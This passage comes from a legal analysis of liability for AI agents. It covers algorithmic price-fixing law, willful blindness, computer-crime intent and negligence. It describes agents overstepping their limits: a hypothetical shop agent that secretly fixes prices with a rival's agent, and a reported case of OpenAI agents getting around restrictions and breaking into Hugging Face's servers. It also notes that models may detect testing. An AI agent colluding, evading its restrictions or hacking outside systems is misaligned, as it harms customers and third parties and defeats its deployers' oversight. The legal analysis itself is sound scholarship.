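National authorities are also paying attention. *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), from France's Autorité de la concurrence, concerns competition in the AI agents sector. In Vienna on December 2, Austria's chief competition enforcer, Natalie Harsdorf, warned that new technology brings new dangers for competition. *Neue Gefahr* (2026), published by trend, reports that she pointed to the United States, where price-fixing by AI agents or algorithms is already an issue.

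*Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion under Article 101 TFEU* (Ramos Zaga, 2026) proposes shifting the burden of proof to companies through a rebuttable presumption of collusion, based on technical evidence about their pricing algorithms. To rebut it, companies would have to show that they had built in safeguards an outsider could audit. Like Wathelet's proposal, this would make a company's precautions central to its defense. Authorities would also no longer have to prove what anyone at the company knew. The case against some of the Lithuanian agencies failed for lack of that proof.

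## What must a firm know to be liable for algorithmic price-fixing in the United States?

American cartel law depends on agreement, and a company's knowledge matters mainly as evidence that it agreed. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy that unreasonably restrains trade, and courts read those three words as requiring some form of agreement. A company can therefore know what its rivals charge, and even match them, without breaking the law. Courts have not settled whether a company can break the law through an agreement that none of its people knew about.

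In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel-pricing software, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit listed the phrases that courts use for an agreement, including a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". An agreement among competitors to fix prices is illegal per se, so they can't defend it by arguing that the prices were reasonable. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

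### Why matching a rival's price is lawful

When sellers keep prices high by watching each other, without agreeing to do so, courts call it conscious parallelism. It is lawful even though every seller understands what is happening, because each still makes its own decision.

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint alleging only parallel conduct must be dismissed. Plaintiffs without direct evidence of an agreement also need "plus factors", which make independent action a less likely explanation. The Third Circuit looks for a motive to fix prices, conduct against the company's own interests, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as competitors exchanging assurances. The first two factors prove less when there are only a few sellers, since each already has reason to avoid a price war.

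Parallel pricing by the shop's agent would therefore probably be lawful even if the owner knew about it and welcomed it. The message "We both hold at 12" could change that, because it looks like an exchange of assurances.

### A letter to eight film distributors

Competitors can also agree without talking to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors copies of a letter that named all eight as recipients. The chain asked them to require cheaper cinemas to charge at least 25 cents for films that had already played at its own cinemas, and to bar the cheaper cinemas from showing those films in double bills. The distributors largely complied, and the government had no direct proof that they had discussed the request with each other.

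The Supreme Court inferred an agreement because each distributor knew that the others had received the same proposal, and each risked losing business if it complied alone. The restrictions were also a sharp break from past practice, and the distributors didn't call as witnesses the executives who could have denied an agreement. The Court added that it didn't need to find a prior agreement. It was enough that the distributors joined the scheme "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited".

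This rule requires actual knowledge, though plaintiffs can prove it circumstantially. The Court didn't hold the distributors responsible for a letter they should have read but hadn't. In this respect, the case resembles *Eturas*, the European ruling on travel agencies.

American antitrust agencies have applied the same reasoning to software. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), they argued that a proposal for collective action can be an invitation, and that signing up with a common software provider can show acceptance. On this theory, companies could fix prices even if they never contacted each other and sometimes departed from the software's recommendations.

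### What RealPage's customers allegedly knew

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Renters began suing the company and its customers in 2022, and the Justice Department and several states followed in 2024. *AB 325* (2025), a California bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the department's description of the renters' case. According to that description, the renters alleged that landlords combined private data on prices and supply in an algorithm they relied on, "with the knowledge and expectation that other competitors will do the same".

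Under this allegation, a landlord had to know both that it was giving RealPage confidential data and that its competitors were doing the same. In December 2023, a federal judge in Tennessee found the allegation enough to let the main renters' case continue, although he planned to apply the rule of reason rather than treat the arrangement as illegal per se.

RealPage reached a settlement with the Justice Department in November 2025. Under the proposed terms, its software couldn't use competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and RealPage could train its models on that data only once it was at least a year old. RealPage also agreed to remove features that discouraged rent cuts and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. In October 2025, 26 landlords and property managers agreed to pay renters more than $141 million in total.

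These settlements avoided a trial on what the landlords knew, but some government claims remain. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that a judge let five attorneys general seek fines and injunctions against RealPage and landlords, but not bring claims on behalf of residents, because the private settlements barred those claims. A judge has also cancelled the March 2027 trial date in the District of Columbia's separate case, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

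### Two appeals over the same hotel software

Two appeals courts have considered lawsuits by hotel guests over Cendyn software that recommends room rates. Both courts were deciding whether the complaint was strong enough to proceed, so they assumed that the guests' factual allegations were true.

In August 2025, the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled for Las Vegas Strip hotels in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (available on FindLaw). The court held that the hotels wouldn't be liable just because each knew its competitors were using Cendyn's software, since each could still have decided independently to buy it. The court compared Cendyn to a market research firm that tells several hotels what their guests want. All of them may raise prices as a result, but each still has a reason to undercut the others.

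The ruling addresses only the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn, because the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with one another. The guests also didn't allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and the court said such sharing might have changed its analysis. It left open whether a company restrains trade by independently giving an outsider binding control over its prices. A shop whose agent sets prices without approval comes closer to that situation than the hotels, which could reject Cendyn's recommendations.

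The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, urged the full court to reconsider. *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* argued that the ruling would exempt shared pricing software from antitrust scrutiny, even though experts agree that such software can raise prices. The court refused to rehear the case, and the Supreme Court declined to take it in April 2026.

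In July 2026, the Third Circuit revived a similar case against casino-hotels in Atlantic City. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls this the first time a federal appeals court has allowed algorithmic price-fixing claims to survive a motion to dismiss.

The Atlantic City guests alleged more detailed knowledge. They claimed that each hotel knew its recommended rates drew on live, private data from all the hotels, and knew that the others understood this too. Knowing what the others understood matters because a hotel that knows only where the data comes from may still expect a competitor to undercut it. If the hotels also know that they all rely on the same recommendations, each can keep its rates high with less risk. The guests alleged that the hotels accepted the recommendations 90% of the time.

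The hotels' behavior also seemed to conflict with their interests. Casinos brought in about 55% of the industry's revenue in 2019 and rooms about 19%, so an empty room could mean a lost gambler. Yet the guests allege, but have not yet proved, that the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The court could think of no explanation other than collusion. That seems too strong, since inflation and post-pandemic changes in travel could explain at least part of the price increase.

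The two rulings conflict less than the title *Leaving Las Vegas* suggests, because the complaints alleged different facts. Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that claims of an agreement among users can survive if competitors allegedly contributed confidential data to a shared pool, but not if the software relied on other information. On that view, a shop would be at greater risk if it knew that its agent's developer used rivals' private data to set the shop's prices. Merely renting the same model as a rival would be much weaker evidence of an agreement.

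### New York and California

New York's law on rent-setting software took effect on December 15, 2025. Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) calls it the first state law of its kind. It covers software that collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from at least two landlords, processes the information and recommends rents or other lease terms. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 340-B*, a landlord violates the law if it "knowingly or with reckless disregard" sets rents based on such recommendations. The same knowledge-or-recklessness standard applies to anyone who facilitates an agreement between landlords not to compete, including by operating or licensing the software.

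The law treats a landlord's use of the recommendations as an unlawful agreement, so the state doesn't have to prove that landlords agreed with each other. The law doesn't define "reckless disregard". Under the term's usual meaning, a landlord who suspected that the software used other landlords' data and kept using it without checking could be liable. A landlord who never considered whether it used such data would have a defense, even if a careful landlord would have asked.

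RealPage challenged the law as a restriction on free speech, arguing that it bans advice. By the end of September 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan had granted a preliminary injunction, finding RealPage "marginally" likely to win on this point, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The injunction covers only part of the law, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*, and New York has asked the judge to withdraw it. The dispute is about free speech and does not address whether recklessness is a fair standard.

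California's AB 325 amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to every industry. Legislators considered two versions that would have covered companies that should have known what they were involved in, but the final text in the California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) has no such language. The table traces this change using the Assembly committee's analysis and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325* (2025).

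| Version | When using a shared pricing algorithm is unlawful | Could a company that had no idea be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| AB 325, April 2025 draft | The company knows or should know that someone else uses it for similar products | Yes, if it should have known of the other user |
| AB 325, June 2025 draft | The company knows or should know that it is taking part in a price-fixing scheme, coerces someone over prices, or uses the algorithm as part of a conspiracy | Yes, if it should have known of the scheme |
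| AB 325, as enacted | The company uses it as part of a contract, combination or conspiracy to restrain trade, or coerces someone into adopting its recommendations | Only if a court finds an agreement without awareness |
| New York, rental housing only | The landlord knowingly or with reckless disregard sets terms based on its recommendations | No, on the usual meaning of recklessness |

The April draft would have made ordinary commercial software risky to use. A restaurant might know that the one next door used the same pricing program, even though neither knew or cared what the other charged. Business groups objected that retailers, banks and airlines all use pricing algorithms legitimately. The June draft partly addressed this objection by requiring a connection to a price-fixing scheme, but legislators removed that test too.

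AB 325 defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence prices. The data doesn't have to be confidential, so if the shop and its rival rented the same agent and it read competitors' public prices, the agent might qualify. The shop still wouldn't violate the law without an agreement or coercion. Coercion could include a software company hiding a seller's listings because the seller rejected a recommended price.

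The law also makes it easier to start a case. A complaint must make an agreement plausible, but it doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. This could matter a lot for AI agents, because the companies hold the messages and customers normally see only the prices. If a court dismisses the complaint, customers may never see those messages. A related law raised the maximum corporate criminal fine to $6 million and created civil penalties of up to $1 million (Alston & Bird, 2025).

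### An agreement that no human knew of

In the shop's first 20 days, its agent and the rival's agreed on a price of 12 without anyone at either company knowing. In both hotel cases, by contrast, people chose the software and allegedly understood how it worked.

The argument for liability is that the agents' messages are the companies' agreement. Each company gave its agent authority to set prices and a way to contact competitors. One agent proposed a price, the other accepted, and both companies charged it. If two sales managers had written the same messages, a court would have direct evidence of price-fixing.

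Contract law supports this view. Almost every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which two companies' electronic agents can form a binding contract even if nobody knew about or reviewed what they did. If a company can enforce a purchase that its software negotiated, it seems odd to let the company deny that the same software made an agreement about prices.

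The opposing argument is that there was no meeting of minds. "Conscious commitment" is hard to find where no person was conscious of the scheme, and *Interstate Circuit* relied on what the distributors knew. The contract comparison also has a weakness, because companies that trade electronically have chosen to let software buy for them, while the shop never chose to let its agent make deals with rivals. California's Senate committee recognized the problem when it wrote that a user could fix prices "without realizing it", and it concluded that without a conspiracy there would be no antitrust violation.

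Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob can't lawfully collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably can't either. The Third Circuit adopted her test, but it doesn't settle whether a firm is liable when it doesn't know what its algorithm is doing. Bob would know what he was doing, and the hotels allegedly knew what the algorithm was doing for them. In the shop's case, the only intermediary is a program, and the owner hasn't noticed it communicating with competitors.

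The case for liability is stronger when the agents exchange an explicit promise, because a court can find the agreement in their messages without inferring it from prices. It is weaker if the court requires a person to have made the commitment. California's AB 316 limits a company's ability to blame an AI system's autonomy, but customers suing under AB 325 would still need to prove an agreement or coercion.

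The question is easier from day 20 if the engineer read an alert that quoted the agreement, because customers could then argue that the shop knowingly joined the scheme. The shop might still dispute whether her knowledge counts as the company's.

The date also affects the damages. American antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their loss, so the customers' claim is worth 360,000 if the shop is liable for all 60 days and 240,000 if it is liable only from day 20. The shop could owe more, because each participant in a price-fixing conspiracy is generally liable for the losses that all of them caused, including losses to the rival's customers.

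A prosecutor would have to prove more than customers suing the firm would. In *United States v. U.S. Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a criminal antitrust case requires proof of intent, which the prosecutor can't presume just because prices were affected.

### Prohibiting collusive algorithms without an agreement

Some scholars think that the search for an agreement will fail when software learns to collude. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), the economist Joseph Harrington proposed instead prohibiting pricing algorithms that have certain collusive properties, such as rewarding a competitor for keeping its price high and punishing it for a price cut. Investigators could examine the code, or feed the algorithm invented market data and see what it does. Companies could run the same tests before using an algorithm.

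Under this approach, liability wouldn't depend on whether a manager knew what the algorithm had learned, or whether the algorithm had ever sent a message. The statistical audit described by Hartline and colleagues would have a similar effect if regulators treated failing it as an offense.

The main objection is that such a prohibition could catch ordinary price-matching. Suppose a shop's rival cuts its price from 12 to 11. One pricing program matches the cut, which looks like normal competition. Another drops to 8 for a week, then returns to 12 as soon as the rival does. This looks like punishment, because it gives up profit to make the rival's cut expensive. But simple matching can also keep prices high, because a rival that expects the shop to match every cut immediately has little reason to make one.

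A law broad enough to cover both programs would also make a petrol station liable for following the prices of the one across the road. It would be hard to enforce, because a court can order companies to stop making agreements but can't sensibly order them to ignore their competitors' prices. Donald Turner, who later led the Justice Department's antitrust division, raised this problem about human sellers in 1962.

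Harrington's focus on punishment partly answers this, since investigators could prohibit the second program and permit the first. The distinction is easier to apply to a program with fixed rules than to a language model, which may respond differently to a small change in wording or detect that it is being tested. A rule this narrow would also allow some harmful parallel pricing.

Michal Gal, a law professor, has explored approaches that interfere less with ordinary pricing. Gal's *Algorithms as Illegal Agreements* (2019) examines when a company's choices about its algorithm could count as plus factors or as practices that make collusion easier. For example, a company might, without any legitimate reason, make its pricing rules easy for competitors' algorithms to read. Under this approach, courts would still require an agreement but could consider more evidence of one. Gal's *Limiting Algorithmic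 Coordination* (2023) suggests remedies that don't require proof of an agreement, such as temporarily freezing one competitor's price so that the others can undercut it.

Congress has considered a rule based on data instead. Senator Amy Klobuchar's Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act would presume it unlawful to use a pricing algorithm that incorporates competitors' nonpublic data or was trained on it. The presumption would not apply to the petrol station, because the price across the road is public, but it might apply to the shop, because its rival's private promise to hold its price at 12 is arguably nonpublic data.

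## When does criminal law treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge?

American courts often accept willful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of a strongly suspected fact, in place of knowledge. The doctrine matters if the shop's engineer guessed what was in the message log and chose not to look, because she then lacked actual knowledge of the price agreement. It is much less useful against a company whose agents break into someone else's computers, since computer break-in crimes usually require intent.

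### A hidden compartment

The best-known American decision on deliberate ignorance is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976). A stranger in a Tijuana bar offered Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States. There was evidence that Jewell knew the car had a secret compartment, but he testified that he didn't know the compartment contained 110 pounds of marijuana. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him even if he was unaware of the drugs, as long as his ignorance came entirely from a "conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth".

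The appeals court upheld the conviction by nine votes to four. The majority considered deliberate ignorance to be as blameworthy as knowledge, and pointed out that people commonly say they "know" things they aren't completely sure of. It also feared that drug couriers would escape conviction by deliberately not looking.

The majority relied on section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, under which a person knows a fact if he is "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless he actually believes the opposite. Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented and argued that the jury instructions didn't meet this standard. The judge hadn't told jurors that they could convict Jewell only if he thought it highly probable that there were drugs, or that they had to acquit him if he believed there were none. Kennedy argued that a child who brings home a wrapped package from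 his mother, and deliberately doesn't find out what is inside, is innocent unless he thinks it very likely that the package contains drugs.

As Simons (2022) observes, a person can count as knowing a fact under the Code without having deliberately avoided learning it. A driver who thought it highly probable that a compartment held drugs would count as knowing about them even if he had no way to open it.

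### A copied fryer

The Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011) set a stricter test. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong appliance maker, bought an SEB deep fryer made for sale abroad, which carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It hired a lawyer to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't tell him about the copying. The lawyer missed SEB's patent, and Pentalpha then sold the fryers to an American company. SEB sued, and had to prove that Pentalpha knew it was encouraging patent infringement.

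The Court held that SEB could do this by proving willful blindness, which has two conditions:

- The defendant believed there was a high probability that the fact existed.
- The defendant took deliberate actions to avoid learning it.

The evidence against Pentalpha was strong enough on both requirements. The Court could see no reason for Pentalpha to hide the copying from its lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

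The two conditions require more than recklessness, which requires only awareness of a substantial and unjustified risk, and more than negligence, which requires no awareness. The lower court had required only "deliberate indifference" to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that test because a known risk may be far from highly probable, and because a person can be indifferent without trying to avoid the truth.

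If the shop's owner has read that her agent's model sometimes fixes prices, and she uses it anyway without taking precautions, she may be reckless. If she has never thought about the possibility, she is negligent at most. If she sees an email from the rival thanking her agent for "keeping to 12", and tells her staff never to open the message log, she is probably willfully blind.

*Global-Tech* was a civil case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* suggests that its test could govern every federal crime that requires knowledge. It describes the case as the first Supreme Court decision to hold that willful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge. The Ninth Circuit's *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, a model jury instruction, now contains both of the test's conditions. It also tells jurors not to find knowledge if the defendant actually believed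 there were no drugs, or was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish".

### Is deliberate ignorance as bad as knowledge?

Sarch (2019), in *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant*, imagines the chief executive of a carmaker who correctly suspects that his managers are committing fraud by falsifying emissions tests. When his advisers offer to investigate, he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never to mention the subject again.

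Sarch accepts that the executive doesn't know about the fraud, but argues that courts can treat him as if he did, provided he is as culpable as an otherwise identical executive who knew. If ignorance were always an excuse, people could profit from crimes by making sure they never saw proof.

The executive is at least reckless, since he suspects fraud and carries on. According to a review of Sarch's book, *Sarch, Alexander. Criminally Ignorant* (2020), such a person is as culpable as someone with knowledge because he also fails in a duty to make reasonable inquiries. If so, it should matter how easily he could have checked. An executive who refuses to read a one-page report is harder to excuse than one who declines to pay for a year-long investigation that may find nothing.

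Husak and Callender object in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (1994) that courts convict some willfully ignorant people of crimes whose definitions they don't meet. Suppose Smith and Jones each find a gem and correctly believe, on the same inconclusive evidence, that it is a diamond. Jones also has a ruby and knows he could find out for certain by checking whether the gem scratches it, but he doesn't want to know. His refusal gives him no more evidence than Smith has, so if Smith doesn't know that his gem is a diamond, Jones doesn't know that his is one either.

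Husak and Callender think it would be irrelevant for a prosecutor to reply that Jones is more to blame than Smith. Under the principle of legality, the state may punish people only for what the law already prohibits, and a law against knowingly carrying drugs doesn't cover everyone who behaves equally badly.

They also discuss Robin Charlow, another legal scholar, who takes criminal knowledge to be simply a correct belief. On that view, a driver who rightly believes that his car contains drugs knows it, even if his evidence is poor, so a court needs no special doctrine to convict him. Convicting a driver who only suspects it means punishing him for knowledge he lacks. Kennedy, by then a Supreme Court justice and the only dissenter in *Global-Tech*, likewise wrote that willful blindness "is not knowledge".

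This objection is hard to answer as a point about the meaning of "knowledge", and Sarch mostly concedes it. It is weaker as an argument about what the law should be, because legislators can add other mental states to a statute. New York's rent-software law, for example, covers landlords who act recklessly as well as those who act knowingly. Sarch also suggests changing statutes where the courts' justifications for the doctrine fall short.

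### Unread logs and closed alerts

A deployer usually has to infer what its agents are doing from incomplete evidence, so it matters how likely something must be to count as "highly probable." Husak and Callender describe two tourists who each agree to carry a suitcase for a stranger after the stranger assures them that one of the two suitcases is empty. Neither tourist thinks it highly probable that he is carrying drugs, but Husak and Callender would still call both willfully ignorant. Sarch similarly thinks that a suspicion of 30% or 40% can be enough. The wording of *Global-Tech* suggests a higher threshold.

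The probability that a single alert is real may fall below all of these figures, since only about 8% of alerts were real in the earlier monitoring example. But a manager who has every alert closed unread may still be almost certain that she is dismissing some real ones. She probably meets the first condition if the crime requires her to know only that some of the company's agents are harming people, but probably not if it requires her to know about one particular agreement. *Global-Tech* doesn't settle this, because it concerned a single product that Pentalpha itself had copied.

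The second condition raises another problem, because the Supreme Court required "deliberate actions" and most deployers that stay ignorant do so by doing nothing. A conscious decision not to open a log may still be enough, because the Court listed, among the decisions that agreed with its test, an Eighth Circuit ruling under which ignorance is deliberate if a person "intentionally failed to investigate" suspicious facts.

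The table applies the two conditions to five choices a deployer might make.

| Choice | Is it willful blindness? | Evidence that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Never reading the logs | Usually not, unless somebody strongly suspected harm and decided not to look | Complaints or warnings the person had seen, and any instruction to leave the logs alone |
| Deleting logs early | Yes, if somebody strongly suspected harm and deleted them to avoid learning more | When the deletion schedule changed, who asked for it, and which agents it covered |
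| Switching off a monitor for a test | Usually not, if the test required it | Whether the monitor would have affected the results, and what earlier tests had revealed |
| Closing an alert without inquiry | Only if the person thought it was probably real and chose not to check | What the alert displayed, how long it was open, and what the person told colleagues |
| Ordering profit at any cost | Not by itself | Whether the manager expected a crime, and whether staff were free to report how the agent made its money |

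Failing to read a log is easier to excuse when there is too much to read. Husak and Callender would count a person as willfully ignorant only if she passed up a quick, reliable and ordinary way of finding out. The shop's engineer could have opened the log in seconds. One person would have needed weeks to read everything that OpenAI's agents posted, though a search or a small sample might have been enough to find out.

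Early deletion is the clearest case of a deliberate action, but companies also delete records to save money or protect privacy. If the shop had begun erasing all its logs after 30 days long before it used agents, the policy would be little evidence of anyone's state of mind. Deletion would be much stronger evidence of deliberate ignorance if a manager received a complaint about prices on Monday and on Tuesday arranged for the pricing agent's logs, and no others, to be erased every night.

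The test case is harder because a person can have a good reason for not knowing something. Deborah Hellman's *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) argues that some lawyers and doctors are justified in not finding out whether a client or patient is telling the truth. Hellman considers contrived ignorance culpable when the decision to remain ignorant is unjustified. A company testing how its agents behave without a monitor could claim such a justification, at least while the test lasts. The claim would be weaker if the monitor could have recorded everything without the agents noticing.

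OpenAI's reason for leaving off its product safeguards in July doesn't explain why the monitors were missing. But nothing the company has published suggests that anyone kept the monitors off to avoid learning about an attack, or thought it highly probable that agents were attacking an outside company. On that evidence, recklessness or negligence is a more plausible accusation than willful blindness.

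Whether the law treats the shop's engineer as knowing depends on what she was thinking. If she cleared the alert at the end of a long shift without reading it, she was careless. If she guessed that the log contained a price agreement and closed the alert to avoid dealing with it, she probably meets both conditions. According to Sarch, some appeals courts also require that the person stayed ignorant in order to have a defense if caught. An engineer who only wanted to go home could deny that motive.

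Telling an agent to make as much money as possible doesn't hide anything from the manager who gives the order. Andon Labs gave its vending agents almost that instruction and then studied everything they did. An order such as "hit the target, and I don't want to hear how" is closer to the carmaker's case. The order would be even more incriminating if the manager had read that the same model joined cartels in tests.

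### Computer crimes require intent

Hacking laws present a different obstacle. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a protected computer without authorization and obtain information from it. OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face, but it is doubtful that anyone at OpenAI intended it.

*AI Gone Rogue*, an analysis for the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), describes a possible way around this. One provision of the CFAA covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". The analysis suggests that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world could count as reckless. Victims might also sue under the Act's civil provision.

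Recklessness in this provision applies only to the damage, so the prosecutor still has to prove intentional access. Cohen and colleagues wrote on August 3, before OpenAI disclosed that its staff had seen agents getting around their restrictions in May and June. Those observations make it easier to argue that OpenAI knew of a risk, but being aware that agents might escape is different from intending them to enter Hugging Face's servers.

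Willful blindness doesn't fill this gap, because it substitutes for knowledge but the statute requires intent. Even Sarch, who wants to extend the doctrine in other directions, argues that culpable ignorance alone should never count as purpose. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if OpenAI's staff had discovered the breach on July 11 and left the agents running.

Cohen and colleagues also cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld a CFAA conviction over a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers. The program needed no further direction from Morris and spread further than he had intended, but losing control of it did not free him from liability.

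But Morris had released a program designed to get into other people's computers. His mistake was about how far it would spread. OpenAI wanted its agents to attack targets inside a test, not an outside company's servers. The comparison is even weaker for Anthropic's incidents, since its staff believed that Claude's targets were simulated. *Morris* would fit better if a company had sent agents to look for weaknesses in strangers' computers and the agents had broken into more computers than the company expected.

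Their other example has a similar limitation. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a federal court let a lawsuit proceed after a remote software update damaged a car's system. Porsche had sent the update deliberately, even though it hadn't meant to cause the damage.

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. This could lead to more prosecutions, but an executive order can't change the mental state that Congress wrote into the statute.

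British law raises the same issue. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend to secure unauthorized access, and that no one appears to have intended that here. The law firm sees a possible gap in the legislation where a company negligently or recklessly releases a system that causes this kind of harm. It adds that the next company in OpenAI's position may find it harder to claim it couldn't have foreseen the consequences. That would help prove recklessness or negligence, but section 1 would still require intent.

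Laws that punish recklessness avoid the problem. Anyone who is willfully blind is at least reckless, so prosecutors using these laws don't need to rely on willful blindness. Convictions may still be hard to get. Just Security's guide describes how Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in one of its Pintos. Prosecutors argued that executives had known the fuel tank was dangerous and put cost savings first, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming service, but found no basis for charging the company.

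### Helping with someone else's crime

A company can also be liable for helping another person commit a crime. This matters most to developers, whose customers may misuse rented agents. According to Just Security's guide, aiding and abetting requires deliberately helping with the aim of making the crime succeed, so knowing that some customers are breaking the law isn't enough.

The Supreme Court took a similar approach to civil liability in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case under the Antiterrorism Act about platforms that terrorists had used. The Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". A company doesn't meet that standard by offering a general service that it knows some people misuse, or by failing to do more to stop them.

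The American government's case against FedEx illustrates the difference between knowing about a crime and taking part in it. In 2014, prosecutors charged the company with helping illegal online pharmacies distribute drugs, alleging that officials had warned it several times. FedEx had given these pharmacies the same delivery service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial, after the judge expressed doubt that they could prove intent.

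According to the indictment, staff at Backpage, a classified advertising website, edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. They also capped the number of alerts Backpage sent to a national center for missing and exploited children. Two executives pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others.

A developer that rents the same pricing agent to thousands of shops, knowing that a few agents will probably collude, looks more like FedEx. It would look more like Backpage if it built a feature that helped competing agents find each other and advertised the higher prices that followed. The same is true if it limited how many collusion alerts its customers received because the collusion was good for sales.

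Aiding and abetting also requires someone else to commit the crime. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, explains that an AI agent has no legal personhood, no legal capacity to act and no guilty mind. If the shop's agent colludes on its own initiative, it doesn't legally count as a criminal whom the owner could have helped. If the owner deliberately uses an agent to commit a crime, she commits it herself with a tool, so she can be liable without being an accomplice.

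A person probably can't conspire with a machine. Conspiracy involves knowingly joining an agreement to break the law, and if the only parties are an owner and her AI agent, the law regards only the owner as capable of agreeing. Two shop owners who send their agents to negotiate a price-fixing deal can conspire with each other, because the agents are just carrying messages. If only one owner knows about the deal, it is hard to identify a second conspirator.

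Sarch notes that the Second Circuit has let jurors use willful blindness to conclude that a defendant knew a conspiracy's unlawful aims. If the second owner suspected the deal and avoided confirming it, a prosecutor could use that to establish what she knew, but would still have to show that she had joined the deal.

Krook proposes new offenses for cases where an agent does what would be a crime but no person had the necessary intent. They include an offense of knowingly bypassing an agent's guardrails, and strict liability for users when the risk is common knowledge. The guardrail offense would cover a shop owner who disabled a block on contacting competitors, even if she never learned what her agent then agreed to. It would not cover an owner whose agent never had such a block.

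## When does negligence law say a deployer should have known?

A deployer that never considered what its agents might do to outsiders has a good defense to most crimes. It can still be liable for negligence, the tort of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, because courts compare its conduct with what a reasonable company would have done. The hard questions are how closely a reasonable company would watch its agents and how precisely it has to foresee the harm.

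### Duty, breach and causation

To win a negligence case in an American court, a plaintiff must prove a duty to take care, a breach of that duty, factual causation, proximate causation and an injury, as Abungu explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (2026). Hugging Face would have to prove all five if it sued OpenAI there for negligence over the July attack. Foreseeability matters to duty, breach and proximate causation.

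A judge would first decide whether OpenAI owed Hugging Face a duty of care. In most states, the judge considers foreseeability at this point, though Arizona and Wisconsin leave it to the jury at the later stages. The jury would then decide whether OpenAI had breached the duty, considering how likely and serious the foreseeable harm was and what precautions were available.

Factual causation depends on whether the missing precaution would have prevented the attack. That may be hard to prove, because OpenAI's staff saw a warning on June 27 and let the run continue. Proximate causation, which limits liability to injuries of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk, would be easier to prove because companies isolate hacking tests to keep agents out of other people's computers.

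A company that only uses an agent has less control over its design than the developer does. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that such a company must choose an agent suited to the task and supervise it diligently. If supervision isn't practical, the company's decisions to adopt the agent and to keep using it come under scrutiny.

Negligence law often doesn't protect people who lose only money. Herbosch notes that American law imposes no general duty to avoid causing purely economic loss, which is financial loss that doesn't result from injury to a person or property. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost trade, and the California Supreme Court rejected their claim in 2019. The shop's customers also lost only money, so they would probably need competition law instead. To win in negligence,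 Hugging Face would have to show that the intrusion damaged its property or that an exception applied.

The shop example is still a useful test of when a company should have known, because other laws use the same idea. The CMA, for instance, uses a "reasonably expect" test for shared pricing tools.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Two cases from Britain's highest courts show how precisely a defendant must be able to foresee harm to be liable for it. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The explosion was unforeseeable, but it was obvious that a lamp might burn a child, so the defendant was liable. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), oil from a ship in Sydney Harbour caught fire and damaged a wharf. The ship's operators could have foreseen that the oil would foul the wharf, but not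 that it would burn on water, so they weren't liable for the fire.

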